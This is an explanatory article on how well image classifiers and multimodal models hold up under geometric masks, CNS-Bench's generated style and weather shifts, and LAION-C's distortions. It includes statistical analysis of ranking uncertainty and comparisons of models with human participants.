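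Including such a level in an average also shrinks the differences between weak models. ViT-MAE's average is 10 points worse than ResNet50's, and 7 of those points come from opacity 50.

Light masks do little to distinguish strong models. DINOv2-L, Swinv2-L and the BEiTv2 model fine-tuned on 14 million images are within 1.3 points of each other at opacity 50. At opacity 140, their ASRs are 43.6%, 12.2% and 54.4%. A suite for models of very different quality therefore needs both light and heavy levels, and a single average doesn't show which level separated a given pair of models.

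### The same opacity with a different pattern

Swin-L, the predecessor of Swinv2-L, ranks third on circle masks with an average ASR of 18.0% but only fourteenth on polygon masks with 36.0%. Its results on triangle masks depend heavily on how fine the grid is. At opacity 128, its ASR is 15.8% on the coarse 3-4-2 mask, which has four positions per row, and 67.6% on the finer 3-7-2 mask, which has seven. ConvNeXt-L has nearly the same ASR on the coarse mask (15.9%) but only 18.7% on the fine one, so a test with just the coarse mask would have missed the difference in robustness between the two models.

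Swin models relate image patches mainly within small windows, which might make them less accurate when the shapes have a particular spacing. Nobody has tested this, and ConvNeXt-L was also trained on more data.

The two BEiTv2 models differ only in their fine-tuning data, so they make a cleaner comparison. These are their ASRs on each polygon mask.

| Mask | Opacity | Fine-tuned on 1.2 million images | Fine-tuned on 14 million first |
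|---|---|---|---|
| 3-4-2 | 64 | 8.8 | 5.7 |
| 3-4-2 | 96 | 12.9 | 9.4 |
| 3-4-2 | 128 | 17.9 | 20.7 |
| 3-4-5 | 128 | 19.6 | 18.5 |
| 3-7-2 | 128 | 32.4 | 29.8 |
| 6-4-2 | 128 | 77.9 | 49.9 |
| 6-7-2 | 128 | 68.7 | 69.0 |

The extra data seems to help a great deal on the four-by-four grid of hexagons but not at all on the seven-by-seven grid. The model with more data leads by 5.0 points on average, but would lead by only 1.2 without 6-4-2. The two models also differ on which hexagon mask is harder, so which mask is harshest depends partly on the model.

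Over all 36 models, the averages for circle masks and polygon masks have a rank correlation of 0.87. Their correlations with ImageNet-C are just as high, at 0.85 and 0.87, so a model's circle-mask score predicts its rank on polygon masks about as well as its rank on ImageNet-C.

### CNS-Bench: paintings and snow at adjustable strength

ImageNet-R has no severity levels. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) uses generated images whose severity can be varied, so that a picture gradually turns into a painting or disappears into snow.

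They used Stable Diffusion 2.0, a model that produces images from text by removing noise step by step. To make its output more like ImageNet photographs, they learned a new text embedding for each class. Then they trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, for each combination of class and shift. The adapter captures the difference between, say, "red fox" and "red fox in painting style". Write $\theta$ for the image generator's weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the adapter's. The generator then runs with

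$$\theta^* = \theta + s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$$

where $s$ sets the strength of the shift. At $s = 0$ the result is an ordinary generated fox. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the denoising steps, which settle the layout, so the fox mostly keeps its pose while its surface changes.

The suite covers 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts. Eight are styles (cartoon, plush toy, pencil sketch, painting, sculpture, graffiti, video game and tattoo), and six are weather or air conditions (snow, rain, fog, smog, dust and sandstorm). Each picture has six versions, one without a shift and five with shift strengths from 0.5 to 2.5. Each version has 32,028 pictures, for a total of 192,168 images. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers on them.

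Because each series shows the same fox changing, a tester can find the strength at which a model first gets it wrong. Dünkel and colleagues call this the failure point. For a classifier $f$, a picture $X(S)$ at strength $S$ and the true class $c$, it is

$$s_{\text{fail}} = \min\{S : f(X(S)) \neq c\}$$

If a model labels the fox correctly at strengths 0, 0.5 and 1 but incorrectly at 1.5, the failure point is 1.5, even if the model labels it correctly again at 2.

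Failure points also explain why curves cross. If every failure persists at higher strengths, the ASR at a given strength is the share of initially correct pictures whose failure point is at or below it. On that assumption, 73% of the DFN-2B model's failure points for the circle masks lie between opacities 50 and 140, compared with 58.5% of the MetaCLIP model's. The MetaCLIP model has more pictures that fail under faint circles and more that survive solid ones.

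In CNS-Bench, models failed gradually on snow, but many failures on cartoons came abruptly at strength 1.5. Dünkel and colleagues suggest that models may choose ImageNet's "comic book" class once a picture looks enough like a cartoon. The benchmark counts this answer as a failure, though it reflects ImageNet's list of labels more than the model's ability to recognise the object.

### Removing pictures that have lost their object

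A strong adapter can destroy the object along with the photographic style, and a classifier shouldn't be penalized for missing it in that case. Dünkel and colleagues therefore remove any picture that fails at least two of four automatic checks. Two checks use CLIP to compare the picture with text that names the class, with and without naming the shift. The other two use CLIP and DINOv2 to compare the picture with its unshifted version.

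On human-labelled images, the filter correctly removed 88% of those that no longer showed their class and wrongly removed 12% of those that did. Filtering with CLIP's text comparison alone correctly removed 90% but wrongly removed 36%, including many hard images that a robustness test should keep. In a final check of 300 random images from the suite, people found 3 that no longer showed their class.

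One per cent is low overall, but the bad images are probably concentrated at the highest strengths. If all of them were at strength 2.5, they would make up about 6% of the images at that level.

The filter could also favour some models, because it keeps pictures that CLIP and DINOv2 still connect with the original object, and the tested classifiers include both families. Several models from these families have the lowest relative corruption errors in the study. They might have scored as well with a different filter, since both families do well on many other tests, but checking this would require a filter built from unrelated models.

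### ViT and the painting shift

Dünkel and colleagues compared five models of similar size, all trained on ImageNet labels: ResNet-152, ConvNeXt, two vision transformers (the original ViT and DeiT3, which has a newer training recipe) and VMamba, which processes image patches in sequence using a different mechanism from the transformers. On images altered to look like paintings, ViT lost the least accuracy when the style was weak but did worse than the others when it was strong. On cartoons, the ranking stayed the same at every strength.

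ViT's early lead is in how little accuracy it lost, which is less impressive because it started with fewer correct answers. Averaged over all 14 shifts, it classified 87% of the unshifted pictures correctly and 69% at strength 2.5. It was less accurate than ResNet-152, ConvNeXt and DeiT3 at every strength.

Many pictures also barely change at low strength. People could clearly identify the shift in 24% of the pictures they checked at strength 1, compared with 84% at strength 2.5. A comparison at strength 1 therefore mostly measures how models handle generated pictures that still look ordinary.

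The ranking also depends on the summary score. Dünkel and colleagues rank VMamba as the most robust of the five designs because it has the lowest relative corruption error, 0.574 against 0.686 for ConvNeXt. But ConvNeXt is slightly ahead on ordinary mean corruption error, which doesn't subtract clean error, with 0.359 against 0.371 for VMamba.

### How far to trust generated pictures

The best evidence that the generated styles resemble real ones comes from a training experiment. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of generated pictures and ImageNet photographs raised its accuracy on the real art in ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary photographs by 2 points.

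The evidence for weather is weaker. A ResNet-50 trained for the task correctly classified 68% of real photographs of ten kinds of object in snow, rain or fog. Its accuracy on generated weather images of the same kinds of object stayed near 95% up to strength 1.5 and above 68% at higher strengths. Dünkel and colleagues attribute the gap to other problems in the real photographs, such as poor image quality and partly hidden objects. Generated snow may also be easier to see through than real snow.

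Filtering probably makes the suite easier too. The researchers generated 70,000 series and kept only the 46% in which every version passed the filter. If a fox became unrecognizable at strength 2.5, for example, they also dropped the milder images in that series.

Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that the generator inherits biases from CLIP's training data, so a model may fail on a generated image for some reason other than the intended shift. Generated images are therefore better for showing that model rankings can change with the strength of a shift than for predicting the exact strength at which a model will fail on real paintings.

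### When a difference in score supports a difference in rank

To avoid reading too much into small gaps, Dünkel and colleagues treat two models as tied if their one-sigma intervals overlap. Such an interval extends one standard error either side of the measured accuracy. If both models have a standard error of $\sigma$, the intervals separate once the accuracies differ by more than $2\sigma$. For independent measurements, the standard error of the difference is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, so the rule separates models at

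$$\frac{2\sigma}{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma} \approx 1.41$$

standard errors. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 16% of the time, while researchers usually accept 5%. Wider intervals, of about 83%, bring the rate down to 5%. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness* uses this width to compare human results, and simulations in *Contrasting Diversity Values* arrived at almost the same figure, 84%.

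Ties of this kind can't always produce a ranking. If three models score 80%, 81.5% and 83%, each with a standard error of one point, the middle model ties with both of the others, but those two do not tie with each other.

Even without error bars, Zimmerli and colleagues' published scores are enough to check the reversal under circle masks. For an ASR of $p$ on $n$ initially correct pictures, the standard error is

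$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Of the 50,000 validation photographs, the DFN-2B model gets about 39,450 right before masking and the MetaCLIP model about 37,100. At opacity 50, their standard errors are 0.18 and 0.20 points, so the standard error of the difference is 0.27 points if the errors are independent. The measured difference is 3.8 points, 14 times as large. The gap is even clearer at opacity 140, so the random choice of photographs can't explain the reversal. But at opacity 80, the difference of 0.2 points is smaller than its standard error, so the two models are tied.

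Many studies have far less data. In *False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?*, Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues (2025) examined papers from a 2023 medical imaging conference. In the classification papers, the median test set had 500 images, and the winning method's median lead over the runner-up was one percentage point. The researchers estimated that in 86% of these papers, there was a more than 5% chance that the winner was not really better. Supporting a one-point lead would typically take at least 4,000 images.

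That number depends on how often the two models are right about the same pictures. Write $b$ for the share of pictures that only one model gets right, $c$ for the share that only its rival gets right, and $N$ for the number of pictures. The difference in accuracy is $b - c$, with a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{N}}$$

How convincing a half-point lead is depends on how often only one of the two models is right. For two models that are about 60% accurate on 50,000 images, if this happens on 10% of the images, the standard error of the difference is 0.14 points and the lead is convincing. If their errors are unrelated, it happens on about 48%, the standard error is 0.31 points, and the lead could easily be chance. Published averages don't show which case applies.

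With each model's answers to individual pictures, testers could measure the uncertainty in the ranks. They would draw 50,000 pictures at random from the original set, with repeats, then recompute every ASR and rank the models again. *AutoPET Challenge on Fully Automated Lesion Segmentation in Oncologic PET/CT Imaging* describes such a check with 1,000 repetitions for a medical imaging competition. For Swin-L, this check would probably show that fourteenth place on polygon masks is hard to distinguish from thirteenth, since only 0.2 points separate the two models, but its fall from third place on circles would remain.

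Even this check covers only the choice of photographs. It doesn't show how the results would change if the developers retrained the model, or if the testers used other text templates for CLIP or shifted the grid of shapes slightly to one side. It also treats the masks as fixed, although a claim about robustness to geometric masks is meant to cover untested patterns too.

The BEiTv2 models show how much that last omission can matter. If the seven polygon masks were a random sample of possible masks, the 5.0-point average lead would have a standard error of about 3.9 points, many times the sampling error from the photographs. The masks are not a random sample, so 3.9 is only a rough figure. Still, a test with 50,000 photographs can measure the lead on these seven masks precisely and leave it unclear which model would do better on a new mask.

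## LAION-C: distortions rarely found on the web

An altered picture tests how a model handles unfamiliar input only if similar pictures were rare in its training data. When Hendrycks and Dietterich released ImageNet-C in 2019, this condition was easy to meet because most classifiers were trained on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs. But models trained on billions of web images have probably seen plenty of blurry, grainy and badly compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) argues that a good ImageNet-C score may therefore reflect familiarity with the corruptions, much as CLIP's score on ImageNet-R partly reflects the art in its training data. Mintun and colleagues had already raised a similar doubt about augmentations that resemble the test corruptions.

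LAION-C replaces the corruptions with six artificial distortions, meant to be rare even among LAION's web images.

### Six distortions at five strengths

| Distortion | What the program does | Level 1 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another photograph of similar average colour | Tiles 4 pixels wide | 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Shifts rectangular regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 regions, shifted by 8% of the width | 20 regions, by 200% |
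| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent, coloured lines | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with squares, circles, stars and other shapes | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on pieces of other photographs, 16 by 16 pixels each | 100 pieces | 1,200 pieces |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares of a 14-by-14 grid | By 50 levels | By 150 to 255 levels |

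(The paper describes the mosaic numbers as a grid size in one place and a tile size in another. Only tile size makes sense, since accuracy falls as the number grows, and a grid of four by four tiles would leave just 16 patches of colour.)

The photographs come from the ImageNet validation set. Li and colleagues grouped 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and tool, and removed pictures that showed objects from more than one broad class. They kept 273 photographs per broad class, which gives 131,040 distorted images. To score an ordinary classifier, they average its probabilities over the ImageNet classes in each broad class and pick the broad class with the highest average. Mistaking one dog breed for another therefore does not count as an error. With 16 classes, random guessing is right 6.25% of the time.

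The suite reports accuracy instead of an ASR. With only 16 classes, strong models classify nearly all the undistorted photographs correctly, so either measure can be closely estimated from the other. One large vision transformer classified 99.8% of these photographs correctly, so its approximated ASR is almost exactly 100% minus its accuracy on the distorted images.

Anyone can run the programs on other pictures, but the settings have to match for the results to be comparable. *Back to Source* (2026), a paper on adapting classifiers during testing, drew its mosaic tiles from 5,000 validation photographs instead of all 50,000 to save memory. Tiles from this smaller set probably match the original colours less well, which could make the mosaics harder to classify.

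### What the new suite changes in the ranking

Li and colleagues evaluated 58 vision models and reported detailed results for 16 of them. The best two, both from the EVA family, scored 67.5% and 66.8%, while a ResNet-50 scored 19.9%. Models with similar accuracy on ordinary photographs can score very differently on LAION-C. For example, a large EVA model and a base-sized ConvNeXt differ by 2.2 points on the standard ImageNet task (89.8% against 87.6%) but by 25 points on LAION-C.

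The paper also reports that the scores of nine models pre-trained on LAION have a standard deviation of about 27 points on LAION-C, compared with about 10 on other suites. The 27-point figure almost certainly includes differences between levels, because the overall scores of the four LAION-pre-trained models in the detailed results have a standard deviation of only about 10.

LAION-C mostly keeps the order that ImageNet-C gives. Across 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the two suites have a Kendall correlation of 0.66. Kendall's coefficient, unlike Spearman's, compares models in pairs. Without ties, the share of pairs in the same order is

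$$\frac{1 + 0.66}{2} = 0.83$$

so the suites agree on about five pairs in six. If familiarity had badly distorted ImageNet-C's ranking, one would expect more disagreement, although familiarity that helped all the models equally would leave the ranking unchanged.

### How strong is the evidence that LAION-C is unfamiliar?

Li and colleagues give three kinds of evidence. First, they searched LAION for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with similar noise, blur, weather and digital damage. This shows that such pictures exist in the collection, but not how common they are. They don't report a similar search for their own distortions, which might have found examples too, because photo mosaics and glitch art are both popular online. Their glitch program was itself inspired by a publicly available one.

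Zimmerli and colleagues consider such corruptions rare in training images. Their results suggest, but don't prove, that exposure to corrupted images during training doesn't help much on its own. A CLIP-ViT-B-32 trained on 413 million LAION images has an approximated ASR of 38.4% on ImageNet-C, while a vision transformer of the same size and patch width, trained on 14 million ImageNet photographs, has 26.9%. The second model uses larger input images and probably had more data augmentation, so LAION's blurry pictures may still have helped the first model a little.

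The second kind of evidence that LAION-C's distortions are unfamiliar to models is their difficulty. On a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 classes, the models' accuracy levels off near the top, while on LAION-C it is lower and varies more. But a picture can be hard to classify without being unfamiliar. Photographs taken in near darkness are common, for example, and nobody can classify them. The researchers also tuned LAION-C to be hard, choosing distortion strengths so that either people or a base-sized vision transformer would have to guess at level 5.

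Comparing two kinds of model would be more informative. Write $A$ for accuracy, with a superscript for the training data and a subscript for the suite, and take

$$\left(A^{\text{web}}_{\text{ImageNet-C}} - A^{\text{web}}_{\text{LAION-C}}\right) - \left(A^{\text{ImageNet}}_{\text{ImageNet-C}} - A^{\text{ImageNet}}_{\text{LAION-C}}\right)$$

Suppose testers set the distortion strengths so that a network trained only on ImageNet gets 50% on both suites, which makes the second bracket zero. If a web-trained network of the same design then got 75% on ImageNet-C and 60% on LAION-C, the 15-point gap would be decent evidence that it was more familiar with ImageNet-C's distortions. Li and colleagues did not match the suites' difficulty in this way.

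The third measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), compares whole collections of pictures. A CLIP model turns each picture into an embedding, and each collection is then reduced to its average embedding $\mu$ and a matrix $\Sigma$ that describes the spread around it. The distance is

$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2 + \text{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

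It came out at about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, and about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C.

This is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on whether models classify the pictures correctly. But part of each distance must come from the subject matter, since ImageNet photographs differ from web images even without distortion. The paper doesn't give the distance between LAION and the clean photographs, which would show how large that part is.

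FID is also insensitive to rare pictures. If each embedding were a single number, with web pictures averaging 0 and mosaics averaging 8, both with a standard deviation of 1, the FID between them would be 64. If mosaics made up 1% of the web pictures, the FID would fall only to about 63, even though 1% of two billion images is 20 million mosaics. Mintun and colleagues' result for impulse noise suggests that a model could learn from so small a share.

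A distortion that is rare on the web may still be familiar to a particular model. Both EVA models learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest that this may help them with stickers and shapes. If so, the training method itself exposed them to something like these distortions. LAION-C is probably less familiar than ImageNet-C to most web-trained models, but the evidence doesn't show that models have never been trained on anything like it. Its images are now public, so future web collections may include them. *DistortBench* (2026), which tests whether multimodal models can identify a distortion, lists possible exposure to its own images among its limitations.

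### Fine-tuning on the exact distortions

Li and colleagues fine-tuned a large vision transformer on over 336,000 ImageNet training pictures, distorted in the same six ways, to check that the distorted pictures still contain enough information to be classified. The figures are accuracies in per cent.

| Distortion | Before | After | After, level 5 only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 47.7 |
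| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 90.0 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 93.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 92.5 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 73.7 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 14.3 |

Most of the suite is clearly solvable, except for the strongest stickers, where the fine-tuned network got only 14.3% right, not far above guessing. Li and colleagues estimate that the stickers hide 92% of the object at level 5, but this may be too low because, by simple probability, 1,200 pieces placed at random on a picture 224 pixels wide would hide over 99% of its central area.

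The gains for shapes and stickers are less certain than they appear in the table. The table lists scores before fine-tuning of 64.4% for shapes and 24.6% for stickers, but the scores in a separate breakdown by level average 12.3% and 45.4%. The two sets of figures agree for the other four distortions. In the main results, two BEiTv2 models also score about 12% on shapes and 35% to 44% on stickers, so the researchers may have mixed results from two versions of these images.

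These results don't show that the fine-tuned network became robust in general. Li and colleagues trained it on images made by the same programs as the test images, and they didn't test it on other distortions. The ResNet50 networks trained on geometric masks still had trouble with new colours. Li and colleagues say they fine-tuned the network to measure how much usable information remains in the distorted images, and that it probably relies on cues people don't use. They ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

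They also describe the fine-tuned scores as an upper bound that normal models shouldn't be expected to reach. The bound isn't strict, since a smaller CLIP-based transformer scored 98.6% on the luminance checkerboard without that fine-tuning.

### Nineteen people, 2.5 seconds per picture

For the human comparison, Li and colleagues recruited 20 students and excluded one who reported extreme tiredness. The remaining 19 each classified 600 pictures in a dark cabin with a chin rest, giving 11,400 answers in total. Each picture stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the participant then had 2 seconds to click one of 16 icons. The pictures spanned 5 degrees of the visual field, or just under 6 centimetres on the screen. Participants first practised on different distortions, and they earned a small bonus for each block in which they scored above 90%.

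Each person saw only two of the six distortions, so about six people judged each distortion. The "best person" row at the end of the next table therefore averages the top score on each distortion, rather than one participant's scores. ViT-B here is a base-sized vision transformer trained on ImageNet's larger collection. All figures are accuracies in per cent, averaged over the five levels.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ViT-B | ResNet-50 |
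|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 42.8 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 62.0 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 71.4 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 42.4 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 17.6 | 7.0 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 | 47.1 | 19.9 |

On the first three distortions, the best people and the best models are within 5 points of each other, and people beat every model at the strongest level of vertical lines. On the other three, the best models lead by 18 to 41 points. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, given about 380 answers for each distortion and level.

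Whether this counts as better vision depends on what information the models used. At high levels the stickers hide nearly all of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that some models classify the picture from small visible patches of background. Open water, for example, makes "boat" a good guess. Using such clues is a real skill, and people could do it too if they had time to look for them, but it isn't quite the same as recognising the object itself.

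### Different mistakes

To see whether people and models fail on the same pictures, Li and colleagues used a measure called error consistency. Write $p_o$ for the share of pictures that both get right or both get wrong, and $p_e$ for the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If a model gets 80% of the pictures right and people get 40%, they would both be right or both be wrong on a fraction $p_e = 0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.44$ of the pictures by chance. If they actually match in this way on 55% of the pictures, $\kappa$ is about 0.2. If they made mistakes on exactly the same pictures, $\kappa$ would be 1. Measured values range from roughly 0 to 0.45, and the mistakes of some of the most accurate models are not especially close to people's.

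It is hard to judge how low these values are without knowing how often two people make the same mistakes. The experiment can't show this, because every participant saw different pictures. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) report such a baseline for another kind of picture in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of adversarially trained classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between two categories for each picture they saw. Two people agreed 81.3% of the time on average, while 17 other models agreed with people 67.3% of the time. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary pictures, since these were made to provoke disagreement between classifiers. Still, disagreement among people doesn't account for all of the difference between models and people.

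### Why people led under masks but not under shapes

In the mask study by Zimmerli and colleagues, six people scored 93.3% at the highest opacity, and the best of five models scored 87.2%. On LAION-C's geometric shapes, the best model scored 81.0% and the average person 34.3%, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Mask study | LAION-C |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6 | 19, about 6 per distortion |
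| Viewing time | Unlimited | 2.5 seconds |
| Classes | 10 | 16 |
| Models | 5, none above base size | 58, some much larger |
| Overlay | See-through hexagons | Shapes that hide 62% to 93% of the object |

Whether people or models come out ahead depends a good deal on which models are tested. On LAION-C as a whole, ViT-B scored 47.1% and the average person 47.0%, though the average person did better on four of the six distortions. Li and colleagues used both people and a ViT-B to set the distortion strengths, which partly explains the near-tie. People beat ResNet-50 on every distortion, as they beat the ordinary ResNet50 under the masks. If Li and colleagues had tested nothing larger than base-sized models, they would have had little reason to write that models now outperform people. The human lead in the mask study also depends on the choice of models, because that study did not test DINOv2-G.

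The type of overlay probably matters as much. A patient viewer can still follow the object's outline through the hexagons, but a thousand overlapping shapes leave only fragments. Large networks are good at combining faint statistical hints from such fragments. People also found the shapes far harder than the hexagons, so the two experiments hardly overlap in difficulty.

Unlimited time must have helped people recognize the masked images, though nobody has measured by how much. The number of classes looks less important. Guessing succeeds 10% of the time with ten classes and 6.25% with sixteen, a difference of 3.75 points, while the two groups' accuracy differs by 59 points.

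The results are compatible. People do well when the whole object is faintly visible and they can take their time, while the largest models do well when most of the object is missing. Showing the same people both kinds of overlay, with and without a time limit, would test this directly.

### Multimodal models on distorted pictures

Li and colleagues also tested two multimodal models, which accept pictures and answer in text. GPT-4o scored 54.1% on a sample of 48,000 LAION-C images and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50.2%, both higher than the average person's score but lower than those of the best image classifiers. When GPT-4o misclassified an image with stickers, it had usually named something shown in the stickers. These are 2024 models, several generations behind those of late 2026, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody seems to have published LAION-C results for the newer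 multimodal models, but several 2026 benchmarks run similar tests.

In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 open-weight models on multiple-choice questions about pictures, using 133 combinations of distortion and strength. The models often tolerated heavy noise and compression, but mild frosted-glass blur lowered scores by an average of 8.1 points on the more visual of two question sets, while a severe change in brightness lowered them by 1.6. Enlarging and geometric distortion did the most damage, up to 34 points. This only partly fits the argument that exposure on the web makes corruptions easier, because frosted-glass blur and the elastic transformation are both in ImageNet-C.

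A model can answer some multiple-choice questions correctly without the image, a problem that image classification doesn't have. One Qwen model got 90.7% right with the images and 43.0% without them, a difference of 47.7 points. The worst distortion lowered its accuracy by 29.4 points, which is 32% of its correct answers, as an approximated ASR would count it, but 62% of what it gained from the images. Saxena and colleagues report the second ratio, which better indicates how much of the visual information the model lost.

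Pu, Sun and colleagues' *GestaltBench* (2026) is closer in spirit to LAION-C. Some of its pictures are animal photographs redrawn as grids of typed symbols or sparse black-and-white patches. Others hide an animal in the layout of an unrelated scene. The table compares the best of 11 multimodal models with seven people.

| Picture | People, % correct | Best model, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white patches | 71.4 | 88.2 |
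| Grid of symbols | 68.6 | 47.4 |
| Animal hidden in a scene | 80.0 | 5.0 |

Each human figure is based on only 35 answers, so people and the best model may be closer on the first two rows than they look. The gap on hidden animals is too wide for the small sample to explain, but part of it may come from the instructions. The models had to describe the picture in detail, with a hint about the type of target, and got no credit if they described the scene without mentioning the hidden animal. Given the same questions as people, three of the models still scored between 18% and 30% across all 12 kinds of picture, compared with 67% for the two people who answered that set.

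Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-4o had the top score on the symbol grids, while the much later GPT-5.5 got 0.9%. This drop may reflect a change in how the model describes pictures more than a loss of visual ability, but Pu and colleagues didn't test this.

They also turned four kinds of picture into a CAPTCHA, in which the user had to select every tile with a given target and no others. People solved 66% of the puzzles, while three multimodal models averaged 21%. The gap is large, but people failed about a third of the puzzles, so a website would need easier ones.

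Two other benchmarks from November 2026 suggest that even undistorted pictures remain a weak point for multimodal models. In Su, Lin and colleagues' *HumanSightBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra led with 65.6% on visual questions that people find easy, although a model needed only one correct answer in three tries. The researchers had removed questions that models already answered reliably, so the score understates everyday performance. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) attributes 73% of wrong answers on its elementary tasks to errors in visual perception. Longer reasoning helped considerably with text and symbols, but hardly at all with pictures.
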